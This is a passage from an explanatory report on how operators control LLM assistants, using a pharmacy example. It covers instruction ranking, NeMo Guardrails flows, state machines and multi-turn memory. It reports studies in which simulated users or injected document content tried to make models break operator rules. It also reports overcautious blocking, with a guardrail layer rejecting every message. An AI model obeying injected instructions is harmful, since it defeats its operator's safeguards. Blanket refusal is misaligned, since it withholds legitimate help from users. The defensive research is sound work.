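Each role can add to the limits set by the roles above it, but it can't remove those limits. Suppose the pharmacy moves its four-sentence limit into the developer message. If a customer asks for simple words, the model can follow both instructions by replying in simple words and using up to four sentences. If the customer asks for a full page, the model can't follow both, so it keeps to the developer's limit and writes only four sentences.

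The formula is cruder than a good assistant should be. If the customer asks for a full page in simple words, no four-sentence reply can satisfy the whole request, so a model that followed the formula literally would also ignore the request for simple words. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) sets a more sensible target, in which the model rejects only the conflicting part of a user's message and helps with the rest.

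The higher role's instructions do not always take precedence in practice, because many of them are only defaults. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* distinguishes defaults, which developers and users can override, from hard rules, which they cannot. For example, the model should generally roast a user who asks for it, despite a default policy against abuse.

Ranking by source also can't settle a conflict between two instructions from the same source. One of the designers in the ConstitutionMaker study told a chatbot to give at least ten recommendations and later told it to give only one when asked for a recommendation. The chatbot alternated between the two. Under OpenAI's convention, as Guo and colleagues describe it, the later of two equally ranked instructions prevails. That would favor the pharmacy's suffix, which carries only the user role but comes after everything the customer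 has typed.

To train GPT-5-Mini to follow the ranking, Guo and colleagues used tasks simple enough for a short program to check each reply, such as never using a certain word. During training, another model wrote user messages designed to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule. Average performance on 16 tests of the ranking rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. With a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%.

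A model can pass such tests most easily by refusing anything that looks like a conflict, so the training set included harmless requests that resembled forbidden ones. The model scored 77% for helpfulness on safety-related conversations with these requests and 61% without them. Even with them, users' preference scores for its ordinary replies dropped slightly. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) creates training examples another way, by pairing two text-processing instructions and running a program for each to produce the reply the model should prefer and the one it should avoid.

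### How well current models keep the ranking

In early 2025, models were bad at putting system instructions ahead of conflicting user instructions. *Control Illusion* (2025) found that they followed the system's instruction in only 9.6% to 45.8% of such cases on average, depending on the model. Larger models weren't reliably better, and GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o mini. *IHEval* (2025) stated in the prompt which instructions take priority and found no noticeable improvement.

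McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, report much higher figures for newer models. They tested 32 model configurations, each five times, on 499 conflicts between system and user instructions. On average, the models followed the system's instruction 84.6% of the time. The rate was 98.3% for GPT 5.4 but only 60.4% for a large version of Qwen 3. The tests differ from those of 2025, so the rise doesn't measure progress directly, but the difference in tests is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

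The choice of model therefore matters a great deal to an operator. At failure rates like these, if 1,000 customers asked for something the pharmacy's rules forbid, GPT 5.4 would break the rules 17 times and Qwen 3 would break them 396 times.

Compliance also depends on the type of rule. Models kept to limits on topics and opinions 93.8% of the time, but obeyed a ban on using any tools only 53.2% of the time. An operator who wants no tool use would do better to remove the tools from the request than to forbid them in the prompt.

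Stronger wording also helps. When McCauley and colleagues added clauses to a plain rule, such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override it, average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. When they also prescribed how the model should refuse, average compliance dropped to 85.0%, and DeepSeek V3.1's fell from 88.6% to 41.1%. A reply now had to include the prescribed refusal to pass, so the drop doesn't mean that the models broke the original rule more often. If the pharmacy needs an exact sentence, its own code can supply it more reliably than the model.

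Average compliance was lower, at 69.6%, when the conflicting instruction came from a document or another tool result, although Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100%. A layer that pastes web pages into its prompts depends much more on the model handling these conflicts correctly than one that uses only the pharmacy's own leaflets.

McCauley and colleagues work for HiddenLayer, a security company. Their tests contain only one user turn, so they don't show whether a model that follows a rule in the first turn will still follow it in the fortieth. The decline that *SEQUOR* measured is a reason to doubt that it will.

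Repeating the operator's instruction after the user's message can help with conflicts as well as with fading. Guo and colleagues found that it improved the original GPT-5-Mini's compliance but slightly reduced its capability. After they trained the model, the extra steps they tried improved compliance little further, reduced capability more, and in some cases made compliance worse. An operator who changes models should therefore retest old additions to the prompt and be ready to delete some.

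### Tight and loose instructions

Even if a model follows its prompt perfectly, the designer must still decide how much the prompt should prescribe. *Symbolically Scaffolded Play* (Figueiredo and Elumeze, 2025) studies this question in *The Interview*, a spoken detective game. The player questions two suspects, Mark and Sarah, and discusses the case with a senior detective, the Interviewer. GPT-4o generates the dialogue for all three characters.

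Ten players each tried two versions, one with a tight prompt and one with a loose prompt, for about 30 minutes per version. Half began with the tight version, and none knew how the two differed. The tight prompt specified each character's traits, manner of speaking and limits, and came with a detailed file on the story and characters. Mark, for instance, started out anxious and became defensive if the player used phrases such as "you're lying". The loose prompt gave only a general description of each role and omitted the file's rules for behaviour.

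After each session, players rated 28 statements from 1 to 5. None of the differences between the tight and loose versions was statistically reliable once the researchers corrected for the number of questions. The tight version averaged 4.28 and the loose one 4.07. The largest gap was in repetitive or unnatural content, which players noticed more in the tight version (3.43 against 2.57). In their comments, players described the tight version as "steady" but sometimes "on-rails", and the loose one as "livelier" but sometimes confusing.

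Figueiredo and Elumeze then redesigned the tight prompt. In the new version, the software searches the story and the conversation for relevant passages, selects only the character rules that apply at that moment and combines the two in a template. They compared it with the original on 60 scripted inputs, 20 for each character. GPT-4o rated the replies from 1 to 4.

The redesign did slightly worse overall, scoring 2.83 against 3.08 for variety and 2.93 against 3.28 for relevance. The authors argue that the result depends on the role. The Interviewer, who has to keep the story in order, became more consistent, while the suspects, who need to improvise, became less varied and less convincing. The paper is inconsistent about Sarah, grouping her with Mark in one place and listing the effect on her as neutral in another.

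Based on this, they propose giving each role its own limits, some expressed as numbers between 0 and 1. A suspect's evasiveness would fall as the player builds rapport, and the Interviewer would offer more guidance when the player is stuck. The software would store these values and update them at every turn.

The paper claims its findings overturn the assumption that tighter constraints improve play, but ten players are too few to show that. By a standard calculation, a study with ten players has an 80% chance of detecting a difference on a single question only if the average difference is about as large as the standard deviation of the players' individual differences. Correcting for 28 questions makes detection even harder. The reported overall effect is 0.15 standard deviations, and confirming an effect that small would take about 350 players.

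In their limitations section, Figueiredo and Elumeze make the narrower claim that there was no large difference for first-time players, which is plausible. But they also report that longer prompts made the characters slower to answer, so the wait may have offset any improvement in the dialogue. The evidence for treating roles differently is even weaker, because it comes from a language model's ratings and not from players. The idea is still worth testing. For example, a pharmacy could specify exactly how its assistant responds to a customer in distress but let it choose its own wording for an answer about opening hours.

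## Steering a conversation along written flows

A system prompt can instruct the model to respond to distress before discussing doses, but the model may not comply. Designers can make the dialogue more controllable by writing a dialogue flow, a path set in advance that the pharmacy's own code follows to determine the next step. For example, the assistant might ask which medicine the customer means, wait for the answer and then look up the leaflet.

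Controlling which step comes next is different from controlling how the assistant words it. The pharmacy may require the assistant to ask a child's age before giving a dose, but not care how it phrases the question. For the helpline message, the pharmacy will probably want to set the exact wording too. A four-sentence limit constrains the wording but not the step.

Older telephone systems fixed each step of the conversation and its wording in advance, while a language model on its own determines both during the conversation. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source toolkit, lets the designer fix the step and then either write the sentence or leave it to the model.

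### One message through NeMo Guardrails

Designers write flows for the toolkit in Colang, a small language that looks like a mix of English and Python. In the notation of NVIDIA's *Colang 1.0 Language Syntax*, the pharmacy's file might include these lines:

```
define user ask about dose
  "How much of this can I take?"
  "How many tablets a day?"

define user express distress
  "I don't see the point in going on."

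define bot offer helpline
  "I'm sorry things are so hard. You can talk to someone now on the helpline below."

define flow notice distress
  user express distress
  $distress = True
  bot offer helpline

define flow answer dose question
  user ask about dose
  if $distress
    bot offer helpline
  else
    $dose = execute find_leaflet_dose
    bot give leaflet dose
```

"Ask about dose" is a canonical form, a short plain-English statement of what a message means. The quoted sentences below it are examples of messages with that meaning. The function find_leaflet_dose is ordinary Python code that the pharmacy's programmers would supply.

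Suppose the worried parent asks how much of the painkiller is safe to take. NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide* divides what follows into three stages.

1. The toolkit finds the five example messages most similar to the parent's and puts them in a prompt along with the conversation. The model then writes a canonical form for the new message, in this case "ask about dose".
2. The runtime, which is the program that executes the Colang file, looks for a flow that continues from this canonical form. It finds the dose flow, sees that the distress variable is not set, runs the leaflet function and arrives at "give leaflet dose". If no flow had matched, the toolkit would have shown the model the five most relevant flows and asked it to propose a step. Written flows have a priority of 1 and the model's proposals 0.9, so a written step always wins.
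3. The pharmacy has written no sentence for "give leaflet dose", so the model words the reply. For "offer helpline", the runtime would use the pharmacy's sentence.

The model generates the canonical form rather than choosing from a closed list as older systems did, so it can describe a request that nobody anticipated. Rebedea and colleagues give the example of a travel assistant with a flow for booking bus tickets. If a user wants a flight, the model should propose similar steps. This helps if the company sells flights, but if it doesn't, the assistant could start taking a booking that nobody can fulfil.

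The flow is only as reliable as the model's reading of each message. If the model labels the distressed visitor's earlier remark "express distress", the runtime sets the variable and their question about doses leads to the helpline. If the model labels it "make small talk", the variable stays unset and the dose flow gives them the dose, even though the code works correctly.

### The experiments of 2023

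Rebedea and colleagues tested how well a language model labels user messages and chooses the next step, using 231 messages to a bank, with up to three for each of 77 intents. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produced the designer's label, or canonical form, 77% of the time and the right next step 83% of the time. The second figure is higher presumably because a slightly wrong label can still lead to the right step.

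The newer gpt-3.5-turbo matched the designer's canonical form only 38% of the time, because it tended to word the same meaning differently. When the toolkit also accepted phrases of similar meaning, the figure rose to 73%. text-davinci-003 got 50% right with one example message for each canonical form and 65% with three. Someone at the pharmacy would therefore still have to collect examples of how customers ask for things, which was much of the work in the older systems.

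Small error rates add up over a flow. The best result for choosing the next step was 84%. If that rate applied to each of five messages and the errors were independent, only 42% of conversations would finish without a wrong step. Current models would surely do better, but even at 98% per message, about one conversation in ten would go wrong.

The toolkit could also screen messages and replies by asking a language model a yes-or-no question about each. The team tested this on 100 harmful and 100 helpful prompts. On its own, gpt-3.5-turbo declined 93% of the harmful prompts. With both checks on, the system blocked close to 99% of them, along with 2% of the helpful ones. With text-davinci-003, the checks raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 24% to 97%, but also blocked 5% of the helpful ones.

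Half the prompts in the test set were harmful, which makes stopping six more harmful prompts while blocking two helpful ones look like a good result. If only 1,000 of a million messages were harmful, the same rates would stop about 60 more harmful messages and block about 20,000 acceptable ones.

Two further checks dealt with accuracy. One used a model to judge whether the reply followed from the retrieved document, and it was right 80% of the time on a set that mixed correct answers with subtly altered ones. The other, for questions without a document, sampled several answers and used a model to judge whether they agreed, since invented facts tend to vary from one attempt to the next. It was tested on 20 questions with a false premise, such as when settlers founded an undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico. By itself, gpt-3.5-turbo recognised the problem or hedged in 65% of cases, and the check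 raised this to 95%.

Each of the three stages needs the result of the one before, so the calls to the model had to run in sequence. A reply took about three times as long and cost about three times as much as a plain call. Rebedea and colleagues advise against relying on the toolkit alone where there is an alternative, especially for safety, and recommend combining it with the safety training that developers build into the model.

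### The toolkit in 2026

NVIDIA has since added to the toolkit and made it faster. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists five kinds of "rail", the toolkit's word for a rule or check:

- input rails, which screen the user's message;
- retrieval rails, which filter documents before they enter the prompt;
- dialog rails, which run the written flows;
- execution rails, which check calls to tools and custom code;
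- output rails, which check the reply.

NVIDIA says input and output rails are the most common. Its toolkit began as a dialogue manager with filters attached, but many operators now seem to want mainly the filters.

NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* describes several ways to reduce the delay. Independent checks can run at the same time, so the user waits only for the slowest. This is unsafe when one check changes the message, such as by masking a card number, because another check may read the text before it is masked. The toolkit can also start generating the reply while the input checks are still running and discard it if a check fails. In NVIDIA's example, 2% of requests are unsafe, so the operator pays for some discarded replies, but users wait less for the other 98%. For written flows, one setting combines the three stages in a single call to the model, an idea that Rebedea and colleagues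 were still investigating in 2023.

The biggest change is a second engine called IORails. The original engine, LLMRails, runs everything, including Colang. IORails is faster but runs only checks on messages, replies and tool calls. NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support* describes it as stateless, meaning it keeps no record of the conversation between turns. The recommended way of loading the toolkit picks IORails automatically if it supports everything in the operator's configuration, so if there is even one dialog rail, the whole configuration runs on LLMRails.

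IORails can still run most of the toolkit's checks. NVIDIA's *Rail Engine Support* lists 33 of the 34 input checks and 29 of the 36 output checks as supported. The seven missing output checks all need data from earlier in the process, usually the retrieved documents. They include the toolkit's own tests of whether a reply agrees with its source and whether repeated answers agree. On IORails, the pharmacy could still screen replies for abuse, but it couldn't use the built-in check that compares a dose with the leaflet.

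It would also lose its distress flow, because IORails cannot store the variable. The model might still respond well to the earlier remark in the transcript, but no code would guarantee that it does.

Some newer features exist only on IORails. One lets operators attach a check to a single tool, for example to stop the assistant from reserving more than two packs of a medicine. LLMRails doesn't run these checks, so a configuration with both a written flow and a check on a single tool produces an error at startup. Operators who want both have to write one of them in their own code. Much of the work in the latest version listed in NVIDIA's *Release Notes* went into IORails, so written flows may well fall further behind.

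*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) criticises toolkits of this kind because they typically constrain single inputs and outputs and don't enforce rules over a long interaction. It adds that any guarantee depends on how reliable each check is. The criticism is accurate for IORails but less fair to LLMRails, where a variable such as the one for distress can restrict what happens many turns later if the runtime set it correctly.

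### From a flow chart to code

*CoDial* (Shayanfar, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that writes Colang for people, such as pharmacists, who are unlikely to want to write it themselves. The designer draws a flow chart in which each box requests a piece of information, calls an outside function, tells the user something or asks for confirmation. Arrows between the boxes can carry conditions in plain English. The designer can also add replies available at any point, such as a greeting, and a fallback for when nothing else fits.

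A language model converts the chart into a Colang program, and a designer can request corrections in ordinary language. When the program runs, it does the following at each turn:

1. It checks whether the message calls for one of the replies available at any point.
2. It asks a model to extract every piece of information on the chart from the whole conversation.
3. It works through a set of nested if-statements, one for each box, to find where the conversation stands and what to do next.
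4. If no statement applies, it asks a model to choose from the available actions.

Shayanfar and colleagues tested CoDial on STAR, a collection of conversations on 24 tasks in which people played the assistant and followed flow charts. CoDial chose the same action as the human 60% of the time, compared with 53% for SGP-TOD, the best earlier method under the same conditions. Part of the lead came from the researchers' hand edits to the charts. With the original charts, CoDial scored 51%. The people playing the assistant were inconsistent about when to use a fallback, so the 40% of actions that differed from theirs were not necessarily all mistakes.

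A more useful comparison for controllability keeps the model the same and changes only how the next step is chosen. When the team removed the if-statements and let GPT-4o mini choose every action from a simplified chart, accuracy fell from 60% to 47% because the model followed the chart less reliably than the code had.

The code has to be well organised, though. In a simpler version, the team gave GPT-4o part of the Colang manual and let it design the program itself. That version scored 36%, lower than the version with no if-statements. Colang is rare, so models have been trained on little of it, and a pharmacy that asked a chatbot to write its flows should test them carefully.

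Three people new to CoDial compared it with SAM, an older system that steers the conversation with a trained neural network. They rated how easy it was to understand why each system acted as it did, giving CoDial 4.3 out of 5 and SAM 2.5. Three raters are too few to be conclusive, but the result is unsurprising because an if-statement is easier to read than a network's parameters.

### One step at a time or the whole procedure at once

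Most companies could more simply paste the entire procedure into the system prompt. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra et al., 2026) compares this with a state machine, a program that is always at exactly one step of the procedure. The state machine gives the model only the instructions and tools for the current step. After each tool call, code checks a condition, such as whether the risk level is acceptable, and selects the next step.

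The test consisted of 703 simulated conversations about loans, online shopping and telecoms. A conversation scored zero if the assistant left out a tool call, added one or made them in the wrong order. Otherwise, the score was the share of details, such as account numbers, that it passed to the tools correctly. GPT-4o averaged 0.72 with the state machine and 0.56 with the long prompt. The gap depended on what happened in the conversation:

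| Conversation | Long prompt | State machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing went wrong | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| A tool failed | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| The user lacked a required detail | 0.31 | 0.53 |

GPT-4o followed the procedure without a state machine when everything went to plan. When a tool call failed or a required detail was missing, GPT-4o with the long prompt often carried on, whereas the state machine stopped. A company that tests its assistant only on cooperative customers would see no benefit from a state machine and might reasonably decide not to build one.

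The smaller GPT-4o mini scored 0.65 with the state machine, ahead of GPT-4o with the long prompt, so better control can partly make up for a cheaper model. But Llama 3.3 improved only from 0.25 to 0.33.

Balaji and colleagues work for Observe.AI, whose state machine handles over 6,000 customer calls a day, so they have an interest in the result. All the models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle missing details better. The simulated customers were also unusually orderly, since each was supposed to stay on a predefined path.

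### When the customer changes course

Suppose a customer is reserving a repeat prescription. The assistant has asked for the medicine and the branch, checked the stock and asked for confirmation. The customer replies, "Actually, make it the station branch. And can I take it with ibuprofen?" The customer has changed the branch and asked a new question in the same message.

NeMo Guardrails gives each message one canonical form, even when the message contains two requests. Suppose a customer asks to move a reservation to another branch and also asks whether they can take ibuprofen with another medicine. If the model picks "change branch", the question about ibuprofen may go unanswered. If it picks "ask about combining medicines", the customer gets an answer, but the reservation may still be for the old branch, which they will discover when they arrive at the new one.

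The designer could write a branch in the flow for every interruption. With six steps and five likely interruptions, that means 30 branches, each with a way back to where the customer left off. *FlowAgent* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) identifies this growth as the main drawback of controlling a dialogue entirely by rules. It distinguishes three ways users leave a flow: changing what they want, skipping ahead or going back, and answering a question with something unrelated.

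Their own system replaces the fixed path with preconditions. A hospital booking assistant, for example, can't look up a department until it has checked the hospital, and it can't announce a booking until it has made one. Otherwise, the model may act in any order. Before each decision, the program shows the model which actions are currently unavailable. Afterwards, it rejects any action whose preconditions are not met, and the model has to try again. If a patient switches hospitals halfway through, the model runs the hospital check again. If a patient demands the result before there is one, the program blocks any made-up answer.

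Shi and colleagues tested this on simulated users, with and without departures from the flow. The figures are the share of conversations in which GPT-4o achieved the user's main goal:

| Test set | Preconditions, orderly users | Preconditions, straying users | Prompt only, orderly users | Prompt only, straying users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own | 68% | 32% | 63% | 18% |
| STAR | 43% | 10% | 40% | 5% |
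| SGD | 33% | 7% | 35% | 3% |

The preconditions made little difference with orderly users but roughly doubled the success rate with straying users, though most of those conversations still failed. Shi and colleagues describe the decline when users stray as slight. That fits the share of subtasks completed, which fell from 85% to 75% on their own test set, but a reservation isn't made until all its subtasks are complete.

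CoDial handles a change of mind well because it extracts every detail again at each turn and, if one has changed, resets the steps that depended on it. For the pharmacy's customer, it would detect the new branch and check the stock there. Two requests at once are harder because CoDial follows only one flow at a time. On MultiWOZ, a set of conversations mostly about several bookings at once, its success rate was 78% for conversations with one kind of booking and 55% overall.

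When the team gave CoDial the correct details instead of letting a model extract them, those rates rose to 91% and 75%. Around half of the failures therefore came from misunderstanding the user, which a better flow chart would not have prevented. Using a stronger model, GPT-5 mini, to extract the details raised success on the whole set from 55% to 71%.

*PolicyGuide* (2026) handles the problem of two requests more directly. Its program lists the customer's requests and records where each one is in the procedure. At every turn, a language model that does not write to the customer updates the list. It starts new requests at the beginning of the procedure, leaves continuing ones where they were, drops abandoned ones and merges duplicates. It then gives the main model its next instruction. The reservation and the ibuprofen question would be two entries, and answering one would not affect the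 other. However, a language model still sorts the requests, so it may drop one that the customer had only put aside.

### A layer that blocked everything

A test of a satellite imagery assistant shows how rigidity can spoil an otherwise perfect safety result. In *Risk-Aware LLM Agents for Geospatial Data Retrieval*, Gao, Cumming and colleagues (2026) tested the assistant with no protection, with safety instructions in its prompt, and with a NeMo Guardrails layer that intercepted every message. Simulated users tried to make it misbehave, and a language model scored each attempt from 0 (no success) to 1.

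The instructions in the prompt lowered the scores compared with no protection. With these instructions alone, attempts averaged 0.09 for corrupting the assistant's data requests, 0.19 for drawing it off topic and 0.22 for provoking an inappropriate tone. The typical attempt achieved nothing, but a few succeeded completely. With the layer on, every score was 0 because the layer answered the simulated users itself and the assistant never received their messages.

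Even so, Gao and colleagues found the conversation "overly rigid" with the layer on and switched it off for the rest of their experiments. They don't report how often it interfered with legitimate requests, the figure an operator would most need. A layer that rejected every message would also have scored 0 throughout. The test shows that the layer can stop these attempts, but not whether a less restrictive version could.

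### How much to script

The best argument for rigid flows is that people can inspect them. A pharmacist can read the dose flow above and object to it before launch. The team can test every path, and when a customer complains, they can see in the log which canonical form the model produced and which flow ran. They can correct a faulty flow by changing a line, whereas if a long prompt produces the same mistake, they can only reword it, run many conversations and hope that nothing else has changed. Rigid flows are also more likely to keep working when the team switches models, although the canonical forms need retesting because models phrase them differently.

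If the designer of a rigid pharmacy flow forgot that people collect medicines for a neighbour, the assistant will also fail every such customer in the same way. This consistency makes the fault easier to find, but some customers will run into it first. A model without a flow would probably handle the request, even if the pharmacy had not thought of it. Each new service also needs a new flow, while a capable model may need only a paragraph of instructions.

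Models probably need less help following a written flow now than they did in these experiments. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o or something weaker, and the best recent models follow an operator's instructions far more reliably. But a state machine helped even GPT-4o only when a tool failed or a detail was missing, not when conversations went smoothly, and no comparable test has yet shown that newer models can handle those failures without one.

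This evidence suggests that the pharmacy should use strict code to control actions and leave the rest of the conversation fairly free. The assistant could ask for the medicine and the branch in any order, or answer a question about ibuprofen in between, but the reservation function would not run until it had both details and the stock check had succeeded. Reservations need stricter control because a wrong one wastes the customer's journey, which is worse than losing a few seconds to a mistake in the conversation.

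Preconditions are less useful when the reply itself can cause harm. The pharmacy could block the leaflet function while the distress variable is set, but a language model has already learned the usual doses of common painkillers in training and could give one without the leaflet. For a visitor in distress, the pharmacy needs to set both the next step and the exact wording of the reply in advance.

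## Remembering the session and keeping replies consistent

The variable that sends a distressed customer to the helpline is one small part of the session state, the layer's record of the conversation.

Session state also affects consistency, meaning how well later replies agree with earlier ones and with the facts, role and rules set for the conversation. If the assistant says the station branch closes at six o'clock and later says eight, at least one reply is wrong, even if both read well.

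### Four ways to record the same conversation

Suppose a customer reserves a medicine at the harbour branch and later switches to the station branch. The layer could record this in four forms:

| Kind of state | What it might contain | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Every message in full, including "Actually, make it the station branch." | Code |
| Event log | Turn 3: branch set to harbour. Turn 6: branch set to station. | Code, usually after a model has interpreted the message |
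| Structured fields | Phase: confirming. Branch: station. | Code, sometimes at a model's request |
| Summary or retrieved memory | The customer wants to collect a repeat prescription at the station branch. | A language model |

Only the transcript preserves the customer's exact words, which makes it the best evidence of what happened. But code can't easily act on it. To check the stock at the right branch, the program needs a field containing the branch's name. A summary saves space in the prompt, but what it leaves out depends on the model that writes it.

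Mistakes last for different reasons in transcripts, fields and summaries. If the assistant gives a wrong closing time, the model receives that reply again with every later transcript. If a field holds the wrong branch, every stock check goes to the wrong shop until something overwrites the field. Summaries are the riskiest, because a layer may write each new one from the previous summary and the latest turns, after it has dropped the older messages. If each rewrite had a 1% chance of garbling a given fact and nothing restored it, the fact would be wrong after 50 rewrites in 39% of conversations.

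### A log that code can replay

The event log predates large language models. *Rasa* (Bocklisch, Faulkner and colleagues, 2017) describes an open-source toolkit for building chatbots. The toolkit keeps one tracker for each conversation, and no other component stores any state. The tracker holds slots, which are named fields such as the type of food or the number of diners, and a log of every event that led to the slots' current values.

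If e_k is the k-th event and f is the code that applies an event to the state, then

s_k = f(s_(k−1), e_k).

Applying the events in order to an empty state gives the state at any point in the conversation. The code that carries out an action, such as a restaurant search, can read the tracker but can't change it. It returns events, such as "set this slot" or "clear all slots", and the tracker applies them, so every change appears in the log.

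If a customer turns up at the wrong branch, the pharmacy could replay the conversation up to the moment the branch changed. If f has a bug, programmers can fix it and replay the log to get the correct state. Replaying doesn't help if a model misread the customer's message, because the log contains the misreading, so the pharmacy also needs the transcript.

Dror, Elyoseph and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Persona*, do almost the opposite. They design characters for training simulations, such as a patient whom a student therapist interviews. They prompt the model to keep an internal turn counter and work out which stage the conversation has reached, for example guarded or cooperative. The approach needs little software, but the model must infer the count and the stage again from the transcript at every turn. No code can check either one, although a turn counter would be easy to keep in code.

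### Why a larger context window is not enough

With today's context windows, a layer could send the whole transcript every time and store nothing else. The pharmacy's code would then have no variable to check before making a reservation, and the model would have to work out at every turn that the station branch has replaced the harbour branch. Models can also do worse when a task is spread over several messages, even if the whole conversation easily fits in the context window.

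Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured this with 600 instructions for six tasks, including writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems. They split each instruction across several messages. One problem asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and some of them melt. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before he is ready, and later messages add the target, the rate and the melting.

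Each model received the original instruction, all the pieces of that instruction as a bulleted list in a single message, or one piece per message. In the last condition, GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose which piece to reveal next. The researchers tested 15 models, ran everything ten times and collected more than 200,000 conversations.

Models given the bulleted list averaged 95% of their score on the original instruction, so splitting the text did little harm by itself. When each piece came in a separate message, scores fell by an average of 39%. GPT-4.1, for example, wrote a correct database query 93% of the time from the original instruction, 87% from the list and 46% from the separate messages.

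The repeated runs help explain the drop. Laban and Hayashi define a model's aptitude on an instruction as the 90th percentile of its scores, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could usually still do the task in a good run, but their scores varied much more between runs. Minimizing the randomness of the models' word choice helped only a little. At that setting, GPT-4o's unreliability was about 3 points when it received the full instruction at once and about 30 when it received the instruction in pieces.

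Much of the problem seems to come from models answering too early. They fill the gaps with assumptions, propose a full solution and keep building on it even when the next message contradicts it. At the pharmacy, a model might give the adult dose in its first reply and adjust it badly when the customer adds that the medicine is for a six-year-old.

Real customers often reveal more at once than the simulated ones did. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which uses a similar simulation, tells the model playing the user to be "inherently lazy" and to give only minimal information. But when Laban and Hayashi varied how many pieces the information was split into, two messages were enough to cause the problem in both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Their simulation was also easier than a real conversation in some ways, since the user never went off topic and always had all the necessary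 information.

### Reminding the model or replacing the transcript

A layer can repeat what the user has said so far. Laban and Hayashi tried two versions of this on four of the tasks, with these results for GPT-4o:

| What GPT-4o received | Average score |
|---|---|
| The original instruction | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one list | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, each time with all the earlier pieces | 65.3 |
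| One piece per message, then a final message with all the pieces | 76.6 |

Repeating the earlier pieces at every turn recovered 18% of the loss. The final reminder worked better, but a layer can't use it in practice because the last message can't be identified in advance. Laban and Hayashi conclude that software around the model may be of limited use here and that models should learn to handle several turns themselves.

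However, they tested only repetition. GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with the final reminder than with the single list, although both contain the same information. The difference presumably comes from the conversation before the reminder, which includes the model's own failed attempts. A moderator layer might therefore help more by replacing the transcript with a clean list of what the user wants than by adding a reminder to it. Older form-filling systems do something similar. For example, Rasa's restaurant bot collects the location, cuisine, price and number of people in slots before it searches.

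Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models can do these tasks but misjudge what the user intends. *SeDT* (2026) describes their framework as first rebuilding a single complete instruction from the conversation, then having a model carry it out. Liu and colleagues report that their method significantly reduces the loss in a range of models. The rebuilt instruction is a kind of summary, though, and has the same risks. If it omits the child's age, the model that answers can't look it up, because it doesn't have the transcript.

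### Results from 2026

Training the model itself can solve part of the problem. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each model's performance fell by at least 31% when the information came in pieces. They trained each model to wait or ask when something was missing. They then trained it to match its final answer to what the original model would have written from a single message. On arithmetic problems, the trained models reached 92% to 100% of the original models' single-message performance.

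Long lists of requirements are harder for a model to follow. In *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026), constraints accumulate over ten turns and the model has to satisfy all of them. With one of the study's methods, accuracy fell from 93% to 40% for gpt-oss-120b and from 72% to 6% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

Forgetting may explain little of this decline. Suppose each turn adds one constraint and a model satisfies each constraint 93% of the time, independently of the others. After ten turns, it will satisfy all ten constraints 48% of the time (0.93^10). The same calculation for 72% gives 4%. Both results are close to the measured ones, so most of the decline could occur even if the model still followed the first constraint as well as it did at the start. A moderator layer can help by using code to check each constraint separately where possible.

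Two studies of medical conversations are closer to the pharmacy's situation. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses questions and follow-ups from real patients. GPT-5's average score dropped from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, and Claude Haiku's from 72.3 to 51.9. Follow-up questions may be harder than first questions, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the conversation as Laban and Hayashi's do.

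*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) presented the possible answers to medical questions either all at once or one after another. GPT-5.2 lost only 2.3 points of accuracy when the answers came one at a time. But its rate of declining to choose an answer fell by 29.5 points when it had to defend that decision over several turns. This drop matters more for a pharmacy, because "I can't advise on that, please ask a pharmacist" is often the right reply, and customers in a hurry will push back on it. Later GPT models may well be better at maintaining a refusal.

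### A detective game with a rule check

Consistency is especially hard in video games because players can type anything and enjoy testing the game's limits. In *PANGeA*, Buongiorno, Klinkert and colleagues (2024) present a toolkit for role-playing games that combines a rule check with two kinds of memory. They used it to make *Dark Shadows*, a detective thriller in which the player questions suspects.

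Before play begins, the designer supplies general criteria, such as a location. A language model then generates the rules of the game, the setting, the player's role, the other characters and the key moments of the plot, in that order. The software stores each result and includes a short version of it in the next prompt. A mistake in the rules could therefore affect everything that follows, so it would help for the designer to read them before continuing.

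When the player types something, the check runs in three steps:

1. The software asks the model whether the input breaks any of the rules, and the model answers yes or no.
2. If the answer is no, the character replies directly.
3. If the answer is yes, the model identifies the broken rules, and the software includes them in the prompt for a correction in the character's own voice.

If a player in a game set in 1920 tries to use a laptop, a character might ask what a laptop is. The player learns that the game doesn't allow laptops without an error message interrupting the story. A pharmacy could use the same method for harmless mistakes, such as a request to reserve a product it doesn't sell.

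The memory has a short-term and a long-term part. In *Dark Shadows*, the software keeps the latest 24 turns word for word. It summarises older ones and stores them with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. To find relevant memories, it compares the embedding a of the current text with the embedding b of each summary:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, and it is close to 1 when the texts have similar meanings. The software condenses the best matches again and adds them to the prompt. Each character has a separate memory, so a suspect can't repeat something the player told only to another character.

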